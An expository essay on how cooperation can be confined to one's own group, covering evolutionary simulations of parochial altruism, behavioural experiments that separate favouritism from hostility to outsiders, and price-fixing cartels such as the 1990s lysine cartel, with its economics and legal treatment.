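Because children settle beside their parents, the grid fills with patches of one colour whose members mostly share a strategy. An agent in the middle of a patch of helpers gives and receives help four times, so its chance of reproducing is 12 + 4 × 2 = 20%. A selfish mutant in the same spot only receives help, so its chance is 24%. Its descendants spread through the patch until most of their neighbours are also selfish, and their chance falls back to 12%. They can still receive help from a neighbouring patch of another colour if its members help everyone, but not if its members help only their own colour.

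Agents that help everyone also do worse where they border agents that don't. Suppose each agent on a boundary has three neighbours of its own colour, who all help it, and one of another colour.

| Agent on the boundary | Neighbour of the other colour | Agent's chance of reproducing | Neighbour's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| helps everyone | helps everyone | 20% | 20% |
| helps everyone | helps own colour only | 17% | 21% |
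| helps own colour only | helps own colour only | 18% | 18% |

In *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev examined why agents that help only their own kind come to outnumber those that help everyone. The boundary between groups is one place where agents that help only their own kind have the advantage. Helping across it is a social dilemma, because both sides would do better if both helped, but each does better by refusing.

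The agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model only have to recognise a tag and act on it. Even ants can do this; red fire ant workers, for example, kill queens that lack a particular gene. Unlike the ants, the agents never attack anyone. Those that refuse to help agents of other colours behave as if indifferent to them, so favouritism can evolve without hostility.

Hammond and Axelrod argued that in-group favouritism lets groups sustain cooperation where selfishness would otherwise prevail. Bausch (2015) tested this in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* by removing groups from the model, and more cooperation evolved without them. He also found that the original results were sensitive to assumptions about geography. If agents interact mainly with their neighbours and children settle nearby, helpers are likely to be helping relatives even without group tags. In that case, the tags determine who is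 refused help but may not be what sustains cooperation.

### Objections to the theory of parochial altruism

Critics have mostly targeted Choi and Bowles, who make the larger claim about human history. Some later work supports their model's central result, although similar models can share a weakness. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, a paper on riots in Northern Ireland, lists a model by García and van den Bergh (2011) among those in which altruism towards the in-group and hostility to the out-group evolve together.

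Hannes Rusch's review of the theory, *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), warned of two ways to misread the most widely used models. Fighters may benefit directly from winning, in which case fighting is partly self-interest. Assumptions about how wars work, and how often they happen, may also implicitly make the members of a group close relatives. Choi and Bowles can answer the first point, because the fighters in their simulations lose far more from the risk of death than they gain from victory. The second is harder to dismiss. Choi and Bowles say that preferential association with close kin plays no part, because groups are large and many members migrate. Yet each conquest fills the losers' land with the children of one winning group. If this makes group members more genetically alike than average, then Hamilton's rule explains at least part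 of their altruism, and war promotes altruism partly by increasing relatedness within groups, as well as by rewarding bravery.

In *The Two Sides of Warfare*, Rusch (2014) used an extended model that separates attack from defence, and found that altruism was more likely to evolve for defending a group than for attacking another. This weakens the link between altruism and hostility, because someone can risk death to defend a village without wishing its neighbours harm. In some runs the population settled into what Rusch calls "tolerated intergroup theft".

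Researchers also dispute how much killing there was among early humans. Choi and Bowles report that 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation in the warlike condition, less than a third of the estimate they take from *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (Bowles 2006). Bowles revisited the evidence in 2009 and estimated that war caused about 14% of deaths on average across the archaeological sites and foraging societies he examined. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg disputed this view of foragers in 2013. They reviewed records of killings in 21 mobile foraging societies and classed most as homicides, often over personal quarrels, rather than acts of war.

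If Bowles's figure is right, total deaths from war were well above the level Choi and Bowles's model requires. The pattern of deaths may be a bigger problem. Their mechanism depends on one group destroying much of another and taking its land, and parochial altruists become rarer when the losers suffer fewer deaths. But Choi and Bowles think that most hostile contact was ongoing or intermittent, with occasional casualties, much like boundary conflicts among chimpanzees. They do cite pitched battles among foragers, including one between Aboriginal Australian coalitions with around 700 combatants, but deaths that accumulated from ambushes over many years would not transfer land between groups in the way the model requires.

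Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic reading of the model implausible because of its supporting assumptions. They still think it is worth testing whether the model describes how people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, but their own tests gave mixed results. They found that the same person could be more parochial towards one out-group than towards another, which directly conflicts with the original model, where each individual has a single attitude to all outsiders.

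Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune asked in 2016 whether parochial altruism explains modern group psychology at all. They favoured the simpler explanation that people treat their own group well because they care about their standing in it and expect its members to return favours. This explanation again relies on reciprocity and reputation, and it predicts favouritism without any desire to harm outsiders. Experiments that let people pay to harm another group can help decide between the two accounts.

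### Cooperation across group boundaries

Besides rivalry between groups, *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* lists two other possible origins of human cooperation, shared care of the young and the need to find food together. Chimpanzees are a useful comparison because their groups compete intensely but they do not raise their young cooperatively, which makes it easier to separate the effects of rivalry from those of shared care.

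Bonobos are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, and their groups often tolerate each other. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023) that members of different groups groomed one another, formed coalitions and shared food. The bonobos that cooperated most within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with members of the other group, and they tended to choose cooperative partners. A more cooperative disposition therefore went with a wider scope of cooperation, whereas in Choi and Bowles's warlike population generosity comes with hostility. The study covered few groups, and choosing good partners from another group is not universal cooperation, because the partners may not cooperate with anyone else. But the study does show that apes can cooperate beyond the group without an institution that enforces it.

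Early humans had reasons to do the same. Choi and Bowles point out that groups at peace could use land that enemies would have left empty as a buffer, trade with each other, and help each other through bad years. In their model, these gains keep the peaceful condition stable. Severe scarcity could encourage either cooperation or conflict, since a group could seek help from a neighbour with food or attack it.

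Evidence from modern conflicts is no clearer. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* reports field experiments run before, during and after sectarian riots in Northern Ireland, using measures such as donations to charities and schools. Conflict went with less generosity of every kind, towards people's own side as well as the other, whereas the models suggest that it should strengthen altruism within the group. The samples were small, and a few weeks of rioting are a weak test of a process that is supposed to take thousands of years, so the finding counts more against quick predictions from the theory than against the theory itself.

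A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a pattern, but not that they were true of our ancestors or that no others would have worked as well. Choi and Bowles are careful to say that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that any inference about modern behaviour would have to include learning, since teaching and experience can readily redirect or override human parochialism. Vilela Mendes (2025), in *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises*, is less careful, and draws on such models to explain how humans came to their pattern of parochial cooperation, conflict and growth, as though a possible history were the actual one. Even if all of Choi and Bowles's assumptions were right, archaeologists would still have to find out whether early humans lived in peaceful or warlike populations, and for how long, because the same group sizes, payoffs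 and death rates produce both in the model.

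## Experiments on people who can help or harm another group

Living people are easier to study than early humans because researchers can put them into groups, give them money, and let them help or harm insiders and outsiders by known amounts. Disposition and scope are distinct if people who are equally generous to insiders differ in how they treat outsiders. The two could still be correlated, either because generous people tend to be generous to everyone or because they tend to be especially devoted to their own group.

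### Groups with nothing behind them

Much of this research uses a method that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues introduced in 1971. They asked schoolboys in Bristol to estimate how many dots had appeared on a screen, then assigned them to two groups at random but told them the groups were based on whether they had guessed high or low. Each boy divided points, worth small amounts of money, between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give himself anything. Most boys gave more to the member of their own group.

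One answer sheet offered thirteen pairs of payments, running from 7 points for the insider and 1 for the outsider up to 19 and 25. Each step along the row gave the insider 1 more point and the outsider 2 more. A boy who cared only about the insider, or equally about both, would choose 19 and 25. Choosing 7 and 1 makes sense only if a boy gives the outsider's points a negative weight more than half the size of the weight he gives the insider's. Many boys gave up some points for their own group to keep it ahead of the other. A boy who stopped near the middle, at about 13 and 13, must also have wanted something else, such as an even split, because a boy with fixed weights would choose one end or the other.

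The experimenters used arbitrary labels because members of real groups share a history. Two supporters of a football club may have friends in common, remember the same insults and expect to meet again, so when one helps the other, an observer can't tell which of these is the reason. Because the labels were random, the two groups of boys did not differ systematically in character or past, so the label itself must have led them to favour insiders. Researchers have since run similar tests on adults and, more recently, on AI agents.

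A label can still give people a reason to expect something in return if they assume group members look after each other. Later experiments suggest this expectation matters.

### How much people favour insiders

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the results of experiments in which people could give something up to help others, and found a small to medium bias towards insiders. *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) cites an effect of 0.42 for social dilemmas from the same analysis. This is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If cooperation follows a bell curve, 0.42 means that the average level of cooperation with insiders is higher than about 66% of individual levels with outsiders,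 compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Balliet and colleagues found a stronger bias toward insiders when both parties knew each other's group than when only one did, and when both chose at the same time rather than in turn. Both results fit the idea that people expect insiders to cooperate. Someone whose partner doesn't know that they share a group has less reason to expect special treatment, and someone who has already seen the partner's choice doesn't need to guess it. According to the review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, it is still unclear how much of the bias comes from such expectations and how much from caring more about insiders.

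The meta-analysis also attributes the bias to extra help for insiders rather than a wish to harm outsiders. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, reached the same conclusion with 18,411 participants. Each participant made 12 decisions online, each time with a new partner and 10 units of money. Any unit they gave away doubled in value for the partner, who had the same choice. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner, or someone of unstated nationality. People gave more to compatriots than to other partners, with an effect size of 0.22. The bias was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and was in the same direction in the other three.

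The partners with no stated nationality provide a baseline, since a person who is hostile to foreigners should give less to a foreigner than to one of these partners. But Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their game is not ideal for detecting hostility. The worst a player can do to a foreigner is give nothing, and a merely selfish player does that too.

The general level of giving varied more between nations than the bias did. Four of the samples show that one is a poor predictor of the other.

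| Nation | Average share of money given away | Bias towards compatriots (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 33.8% | 0.16 |
| Bolivia | 49.5% | 0.15 |
| China | 35.8% | 0.38 |
| Canada | 44.8% | 0.40 |

Japanese participants gave the least of any nation and Bolivians the most, yet both favoured compatriots by about the same amount. Most national samples had around 400 people, so chance accounts for some of the differences between nations in this bias. Still, people gave more in nations that historically had less infectious disease and that offered more opportunity to form new relationships, but neither condition predicted the bias.

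For half of the decisions, Romano and colleagues also told participants that their choices would be published online under a pseudonym. This raised giving to everyone and left the bias unchanged, so publicity strengthened disposition without altering scope. The result is evidence against the theory that people favour insiders to earn a reputation within the group, but perhaps only weak evidence, because choices published under a pseudonym do little for anyone's standing among their compatriots.

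Bias varied far more among people within a nation than between nations (standard deviations of 1.25 and 0.13). To find out how these people differ, researchers need to offer participants choices that distinguish indifference from hostility.

### Games that separate neglect from harm

In an ordinary public goods game, each player either keeps money or puts it into a pool that benefits the whole group. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) used two groups and let players choose between two pools. Both pools helped the player's own group equally, but one also took money from the other group. Aaldering and Böhm (2020), in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, added a third pool that benefited both groups. They used two groups of four, and each unit of money had the following effects.

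| What the player does with one unit | Player receives | Each other insider receives | Each outsider receives | Total for all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In-group pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Shared pool | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

A public goods game has only the first two rows, and Halevy's game has the first three. Keeping the money always earns the player the most, so unless the player has misunderstood the game, every contribution shows some concern for others or some wish to harm them.

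A unit put in the in-group pool gives the player 0.5 and the other three insiders 1.5 in total. A player who gives each fellow insider a weight of 0.5 therefore values that unit at 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, more than the 1 from keeping it. A unit in the harmful pool gives insiders the same amounts but takes a total of 1 from the outsiders, so its value is 1.25 minus the weight given to each outsider. A unit in the shared pool gives the player 0.4, the other insiders 1.2 and the outsiders 1.6, so its value is 1 plus 1.6 times the outsider weight. Three players with the same disposition then behave as follows.

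| Outsider weight | Public goods game | Halevy's game | Aaldering and Böhm's game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | in-group pool | harmful pool | harmful pool |
| 0.05 | in-group pool | in-group pool | in-group pool |
| 0.5 | in-group pool | in-group pool | shared pool |

All three people would cooperate equally in the public goods game. Halevy's game shows which one is hostile, and only the last game distinguishes the other two.

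Aaldering and Böhm call a contribution to the in-group pool weak parochialism, which they describe as neglecting outsiders, and a contribution to the harmful pool strong parochialism. "Neglect" is slightly too harsh a word for weak parochialism. Both pools pay insiders the same, so a player who gives outsiders no weight has no reason to prefer the in-group pool. Someone who consistently avoids the harmful pool must give outsiders some weight, or at least object to harming them. In this example, a weight below about 0.16 is too small to make the shared pool worthwhile.

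In Halevy's experiment, players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool. When group members could talk to each other beforehand, they gave more to that pool but no more to the harmful one. Cooperating more within the group did not make members more aggressive, at least when an equally good peaceful option was available.

Aaldering and Böhm found somewhat more hostility. They ran their game twice online with American Democrats and Republicans, and once in a laboratory with students sorted by whether they overestimated or underestimated the number of objects on a screen. Each player had 10 units. The averages for the two online experiments are approximate.

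| Players | Shared pool | In-group pool | Harmful pool | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 Democrats and Republicans | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 94 Democrats and Republicans | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 180 students with arbitrary labels | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

The players put between 9% and 14% of their money into a pool that hurt outsiders without doing insiders any extra good. This is better evidence of hostility than anything in a prisoner's dilemma, though some players may have been confused. Aaldering and Böhm excluded online players only if they got more than half of the comprehension questions wrong.

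Aaldering and Böhm also compared their game with Halevy's. Players of Halevy's game put an average of 4.24 units into the in-group pool, while players of the new game put 5.83 into the in-group and shared pools combined. Aaldering and Böhm think that some players of Halevy's game kept money because they wanted to benefit both groups and no pool let them. If so, an experiment without a shared pool can make a universal cooperator look selfish. But the comparison gives this explanation little support, because players who simply spread their money evenly would produce a difference of about the same size. They would put 3.3 units into one of the three options in Halevy's game and 5 into two of the four in the new one. In response to a similar worry, Aaldering and Böhm point out that contributions to the harmful pool did not differ significantly between the games, but their follow-up test could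 not rule out a small difference.

### Whether generous people are more loyal or more open

Social value orientation is psychologists' term for how a person weighs others' payoffs against their own. To measure it, they ask people to divide money or points between themselves and an anonymous stranger. One question offers three options: 500 points each; 560 for oneself and 300 for the stranger; or 500 for oneself and 100 for the stranger. A prosocial person takes the first, an individualist the second and a competitive person the third, which gives the chooser the same as the first but leaves the stranger with less. The stranger belongs to no particular group, so the questions measure a person's cooperative disposition but not its scope.

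Prosocial people might be fair to everyone, or they might be the most loyal members of their own group. Aaldering and colleagues tested this with two versions of a game in which students could keep money, put it into a pool for their own group, or put it into a collective pool for both groups. In the first version, giving to the in-group pool had no effect on the other group, and in the second it took money from them. Across both versions, about two-thirds of the students put more into the in-group pool than into the collective pool.

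The prosocial students put less into the in-group pool when doing so hurt outsiders, by about 2 units out of 10 in the first experiment (101 participants) and about 1.5 in the second (174 participants). The more selfish students invested about the same amount whether or not outsiders lost. A tiring task that made careful thought harder did not change this pattern. In these two experiments, the collective pool created no more money in total than the in-group pool, which might have discouraged people from using it. In a third experiment, the collective pool did create more, and the results were similar.

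Prosocial people favoured their own group, but they cared enough about outsiders to hold back when favouring it harmed them. Aaldering and colleagues take this as evidence against theories in which people cooperate within groups to gain an advantage over other groups. One of these theories is Choi and Bowles's account of war, though a study of students playing for a few euros can only test what such a theory implies about people today.

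When Aaldering and Böhm offered all four options at once, people with a more prosocial value orientation tended to give more to the shared pool (a correlation of 0.22) and keep less for themselves (−0.22), but social value orientation had almost no correlation with contributions to the in-group pool. Each of the first two correlations accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, found a similar association among 4,846 online workers. Those who gave more money to a stranger identified less strongly with their own randomly assigned team relative to the other team, and were more willing to vote for a compromise between the two.

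People who readily feel compassion gave more to the in-group pool (a correlation of 0.20) and, if anything, slightly less to the shared pool, although Aaldering and Böhm had expected them to favour the shared one. Compassion may depend on who comes to mind, and in a game between groups, people could well think of their own teammates.

Earlier findings on social value orientation also conflict. Aaldering and Böhm cite De Dreu (2010), who found that prosocial people cooperated mostly within their own group, and an experiment by Abbink and colleagues (2012) in which prosocial people cooperated at another group's expense. Corr and colleagues (2015) found no connection between people's altruism and their parochialism.

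Some of this disagreement may come from the design of the games. If the only way to help insiders also harms outsiders, devotion to insiders and hostility to outsiders can lead to the same choice. Böhm and colleagues therefore took two separate measurements. Participants first divided money between themselves and an insider, which measures generosity within the group. They then made the same divisions between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves, which measures how fairly they treat the two groups.

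Generosity to insiders correlated with fairness to outsiders, at about 0.5 among engineering and business students and 0.46 among 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two German football clubs with a fierce rivalry. Across all five studies, 43% of the results combined generosity to insiders with equal treatment of outsiders, and 14% combined it with mild favouritism. Among selfish participants the pattern was reversed, with 8% for equal treatment and 29% for mild favouritism. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because someone who likes equal splits will score as generous on the first set of questions and fair on the second. But the 14% had a generous disposition and a narrower scope, so generous people do not always treat outsiders equally.

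The football fans also played a game in which they could help their own side only by taking money from the other. Among fans who were equally fair to outsiders, those who scored one standard deviation higher on generosity contributed 0.34 standard deviations more. Among fans who were equally generous, those who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness contributed 0.31 standard deviations less. Fans who scored one standard deviation higher on generosity also tended to score 0.46 higher on fairness, which reduces the effect of generosity by 0.31 × 0.46, or about 0.14, to roughly 0.2. On average, the more generous fans did outsiders more harm even though they cared more about them, because they also cared more about insiders and could help insiders only by harming outsiders.

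This calculation ignores the small adjustments that Böhm and colleagues made for age and sex, and the effects are correlations, so they don't show what caused the contributions. But it suggests that studies disagree about prosocial people because the weight someone gives to outsiders can be large enough to make them choose a harmless alternative, yet too small to make them refuse to contribute when there isn't one. When Böhm and colleagues gave American political partisans Halevy's game, which has a harmless pool, generosity and fairness reinforced each other in predicting contributions to that pool.

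Honesty-humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, seems more closely linked to openness towards other groups. Böhm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between this trait and fair treatment of the two groups. In Aaldering and Böhm's laboratory experiment, it correlated at 0.20 with giving to the shared pool and −0.20 with keeping the money, but both links fell just short of statistical significance when the analysis included other traits. Contrary to their prediction, people who scored high on the trait were no less likely to use the harmful pool, though few players put much into it, so any difference would be hard to detect.

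### Punishing on behalf of one's own group

People also spend money to punish unfairness that did not affect them, and this too can be parochial. Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) studied such punishment among two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. Player A had 10 kina, the national currency, and could give any amount to player B, who had nothing. Player C had 5 kina and could spend 1 to deduct 3 from A, or spend 2 to deduct 6. C decided in advance how to respond to each amount A might give. The players knew one another's group but not identity, and the researchers varied which of the three came from the same group.

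C protected B much more when B was an insider, whichever group A came from. This looks more like loyalty to victims than hostility to outsiders, because C also punished insiders who were mean to other insiders. The punishment left both C and A poorer and gave B nothing, so C cannot have been acting simply on a positive weight for B's payoff. C may have been angry on B's behalf or wanted to uphold a norm of sharing, but mainly for the benefit of insiders.

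People in A's position expected leniency from a punisher in their own group, and they gave less when they had one. So when the people who enforce a norm belong to the offender's group, outsiders can get less protection, and the offender can have less reason to treat them fairly. Hostility may also influence such punishment in other cases. Schiller et al. point to evidence that third parties from the victim's group punish offenders from another group more harshly than offenders from their own.

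### Small stakes, artificial groups and forced choices

The sums in most of these experiments were small. Romano and colleagues made 10 units worth 25 minutes' pay at the average wage, and in most nations the money was hypothetical. They compared real and hypothetical payments in Brazil, India and Poland and found no difference in giving or bias. This supports the use of hypothetical money when the sums are small, but it doesn't show what people do when cooperation puts a job or a life at risk.

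Arbitrary labels could also understate hostility, because people have no existing grudge against a group defined by, say, underestimating dots. Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch tested this in *Ingroup Love Drives Ingroup Bias Within Natural Groups* with groups in Ethiopia, some of them enemies and some on neutral terms. They found that people favored their own group out of concern for its members, and did so more when they identified strongly with it, whether or not the other group was an enemy. This agrees with the laboratory results, but real groups elsewhere may differ, and hostility does sometimes appear, as it did among the Democrats and Republicans who gave to the harmful pool.

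Some designs force people to rank the groups. Tajfel's boys and the participants in Böhm and colleagues' second set of questions had to divide money between an insider and an outsider, so they could not help both as much as they liked or leave both alone. A mild preference can look stronger when someone must express it in every answer. The options also affect what counts as hostility. Weisel and Böhm, in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, gave football fans and party supporters one game in which they could help insiders with or without harming outsiders, and another in which they could help insiders with or without also helping outsiders. A person who would never take money from a rival may still refuse a rival a benefit that costs insiders nothing, and only the second game can detect this.

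In nearly all of these games, the instructions also tell players exactly how much outsiders stand to lose. Outside the laboratory, people often have to find this out for themselves, and those who benefit have little reason to do so. Prosocial students may have shown restraint in the harmful version of Aaldering and colleagues' game partly because they were told about the loss.

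## Cartels and shared pricing software

The members of a cartel may cooperate for decades, with far more at stake than the small sums that people in those experiments gave up once or a few times. A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices or dividing up sales. Each member gives up sales that it could have taken from the others, so the members have solved a social dilemma among themselves, at the expense of their customers.

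### When a cartel holds together

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product, and a monopolist would earn a profit of Π in each period. If the firms all charge the monopolist's price and split the market equally, each earns Π/n. Any one firm could cut its price slightly, sell to every customer and earn almost all of Π. The others would notice, and from the next period they would all compete until the price fell to cost and nobody made a profit.

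Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It is below 1 because firms prefer to have money sooner and because the market may not last. A firm that keeps to the agreement can expect

Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π / (n(1 − δ))

while a firm that undercuts gets Π once. The cartel survives only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

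δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each extra member reduces what a firm earns by cooperating but not what it could gain by cheating. The same reasoning applies to two animals that trade favours.

Cheating is more tempting when it takes longer to discover. A firm that can undercut for k periods before anyone notices earns Π in each, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, five firms can sustain a cartel if they detect cheating within two years (0.9² = 0.81), but not if it takes them three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

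The condition ignores customers' losses and assumes that the firms have agreed on a price and that no new competitor will appear. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of empirical research, describes how real cartels have dealt with such problems. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical switchgear took turns winning orders, rotating every two weeks under a "phases of the moon" formula. European cardboard producers regularly reported their orders and sales to a Swiss company, Fides, which sent back the totals.

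Punishment is harder to get right because a firm whose sales drop may not know whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less. Edward Green and Robert Porter argued in 1984 that a cartel in this position may have to start a price war whenever prices fall unexpectedly, even if nobody cheated, because otherwise cheats could blame the market. But price wars are expensive for every firm involved, and Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels would rather pay for better information. American sugar refiners let an accused firm argue its innocence before their trade association, and mostly ignored violations or matched them. Bromine producers usually settled violations with a negotiated payment.

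Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were significantly less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Cartels already in trouble have more suspected cheating to punish, so retaliation may be a result of instability as well as a cause.

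### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers feed to chickens and pigs to make them grow faster. Until the 1990s, three companies made the world's supply: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Sewon (then Miwon) of South Korea. They fixed the price from time to time, and it sometimes reached $3.00 a pound. In 1991, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agricultural company, opened the world's largest lysine plant. Another South Korean firm, Cheil Jedang, entered the market at about the same time, and the price fell to about 70 cents a pound.

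Judge Kanne's (2000) ruling on the appeals of two ADM executives, *United States v. Andreas, Michael D*, describes how Ajinomoto, Kyowa Hakko and ADM met in Mexico City in June 1992, partly to avoid meeting where American antitrust law applied. They easily agreed to raise prices, and two months later the price went from $0.70 to $1.05. But they could not agree on how much each company would sell. ADM wanted a third of the market, and Ajinomoto thought it deserved less. With no limits on volume, each company gained by underbidding the agreed price, and in the spring of 1993 the price fell again.

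In October 1993 Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, met a senior Ajinomoto executive in California and threatened to flood the market unless ADM could sell more than it had the year before. He accepted less than a third of the market in exchange for a large part of the market's future growth. The producers then set quotas for 1994.

| Company | Tons for 1994 | Share of the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
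| Ajinomoto | 84,000 | 34% |
| ADM | 67,000 | 27% |
| Kyowa Hakko | 46,000 | 19% |
| Sewon | 34,000 | 14% |
| Cheil Jedang | 14,000 | 6% |

The lysine producers agreed that each company would telephone its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, and that any company that sold more than its quota would buy the excess amount from those that had sold less. In the simple model, a firm doesn't undercut its rivals because it would lose more later than it gained at first. This agreement also removed most of the initial gain. A company that cut its price and sold an extra 5,000 tons would have had to buy about 5,000 tons from the rivals it had undercut. Mimoto testified that under this arrangement "lowering the price is very silly". The producers agreed on $1.20 for the United States, the price held in January and February, and each company ended the year fairly close to its quota.

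The smallest members caused much of the trouble that remained. If a firm with a share s of the market could capture all of it by undercutting, it would need a discount factor of at least 1 − s to prefer cooperating, which is 0.66 for Ajinomoto and 0.94 for Cheil. This exaggerates the temptation, since Cheil could not have supplied the whole world. The others first left Cheil out because they thought its demands unreasonable, then let it in with a quota of 17,000 tons. When Sewon demanded a larger quota for 1995, they dropped it from the quota agreement, though Sewon still agreed to keep to the price.

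The producers hid their meetings behind a fictitious trade association, and one false agenda listed animal rights and the environment as topics. They did not know that Mark Whitacre, one of ADM's representatives, was recording them. Whitacre had invented a story about a saboteur to cover up his thefts from ADM, and when the FBI came to investigate, he confessed to the hoax and offered to inform on the cartel to save himself. FBI raids in 1995 ended the cartel.

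ADM pleaded guilty in October 1996. *Lysine* (Connor 1998) reports that ADM and three Asian manufacturers admitted fixing prices, allocating sales volumes and meeting to check that members complied. ADM paid a fine of $100 million, $70 million for lysine and the rest for a similar cartel in citric acid. Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko paid $10 million each, and in 2000 the European Commission fined the five producers a total of about €110 million. Andreas and his colleague Terrance Wilson received two-year prison sentences, which Kanne's court considered too short for the leaders of a conspiracy.

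The rise from $0.70 to $1.20 is a poor measure of what buyers lost, because the lower price came from a price war that might have ended anyway. In a second paper, Connor (1998) estimated that ADM's two cartels together overcharged American buyers by $116 million to $378 million. Such estimates depend heavily on what the price would have been without a cartel, which nobody observed.

### How long cartels last and what they cost

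Average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed in 2006. The highest average is for Japanese export cartels, which had state support. Many cartels fell apart quickly. Among 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted four to six years. One, in food preservatives called sorbates, ran from 1979 to 1997.

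Cheating ended fewer cartels than the stability condition might suggest. Levenstein and Suslow studied detailed histories of 50 cartels in 19 industries. New competitors broke up just over a third of these cartels, disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter, war and legal action ended another quarter, and cheating ended fewer than one in ten. Studies of larger samples more often attribute breakups to internal conflict, but they generally count cheating together with open disagreement.

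High prices attract new competitors, as ADM's arrival in the lysine market shows, and some cartels attack these newcomers. In a study of shipping cartels by Fiona Scott Morton, a typical price war against a newcomer lasted three months and halved the price on the newcomer's routes. The cartel members gave up money to hurt an outsider, which in an experiment would look like a negative outsider weight. But the members may have been indifferent to the newcomer's losses and only wanted it to leave the market.

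Researchers disagree more about overcharges than about duration. John Connor collected hundreds of estimates and in 2014 reported a median overcharge of 23% above the price without the cartel. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni argued in 2015 that his collection mixes estimates of very different quality and contains extreme values that pull the figures up. After correcting for these problems, they estimated an overcharge of about 15% or 16%. Some individual studies have found no effect, including one of legal Swedish cartels, but another analysis of the same Swedish data found that the cartels raised prices. Even Boyer and Kotchoni's lower estimate is above the 10% assumed in American sentencing guidelines for setting fines.

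All of these figures leave out undetected cartels. Those cartels might last longer because their members are better at keeping secrets, or most of them might have collapsed quickly, before anyone noticed. Public registers from countries that once allowed cartels offer a partial check, but the registered cartels did not have to hide.

### Cooperation without affection

Kanne's ruling quotes a saying of ADM's former president, James Randall: "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." Taken literally, this describes positive weights for insiders and a negative weight for outsiders. The producers' behaviour doesn't support that reading, because firms that put zero weight on everyone but themselves would have done the same. The producers spied on one another, and Andreas got his quota by making a threat. They raised prices because it was profitable, and gave nothing up to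 make customers suffer.

Affection would still make a cartel easier to sustain. Suppose each of five equal firms gives each rival's profit half the weight of its own. Keeping to the agreement is then worth 0.2Π + 4 × 0.5 × 0.2Π = 0.6Π a period to each firm instead of 0.2Π, and the lowest discount factor that sustains the cartel falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

Affection between the firms also makes customers harder to protect. If demand is linear and each unit costs the same to make, raising the price from the competitive level to the monopoly level costs customers 1.5Π. The firms gain Π of this, and the other 0.5Π is lost because some customers stop buying. A firm that doesn't care about its rivals' profits gains 0.2Π from the cartel, so it stays out if it gives customers' losses a weight above 0.13. The firm that is fond of its rivals values the cartel at 0.6Π, so it stays out only if that weight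 is above 0.4.

A little evidence suggests that social ties matter in practice. Joel Podolny and Fiona Scott Morton found that a British shipping cartel was more likely to make room for newcomers whose owners had high social status, and to attack the others. Its members may have liked these owners or only trusted them to keep an agreement. Cartels therefore show that narrow cooperation can last for years without altruism, but not that kinder agents form more cartels.

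### How the law treats outsiders and insiders

Rivals may cooperate lawfully on some things, such as joint research. American courts treat price-fixing as illegal without asking whether it did harm in the particular case, because experience suggests that customers get nothing in return for the higher price. For joint research, a 1984 statute requires courts to weigh the likely benefits against the damage to competition. European Union law is more explicit about outsiders. It allows an agreement that restricts competition only if the agreement improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, and restricts competition no more than necessary. Neither system lets firms defend an agreement by showing that it was good for all of them.

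But competition law also has a limited scope. Levenstein and Suslow noted in 2006 that the United States, Australia and a handful of other countries still exempted associations of exporters. Firms there could form a cartel that raised prices only for foreign buyers, though the same cartel would be a crime if it raised prices at home.

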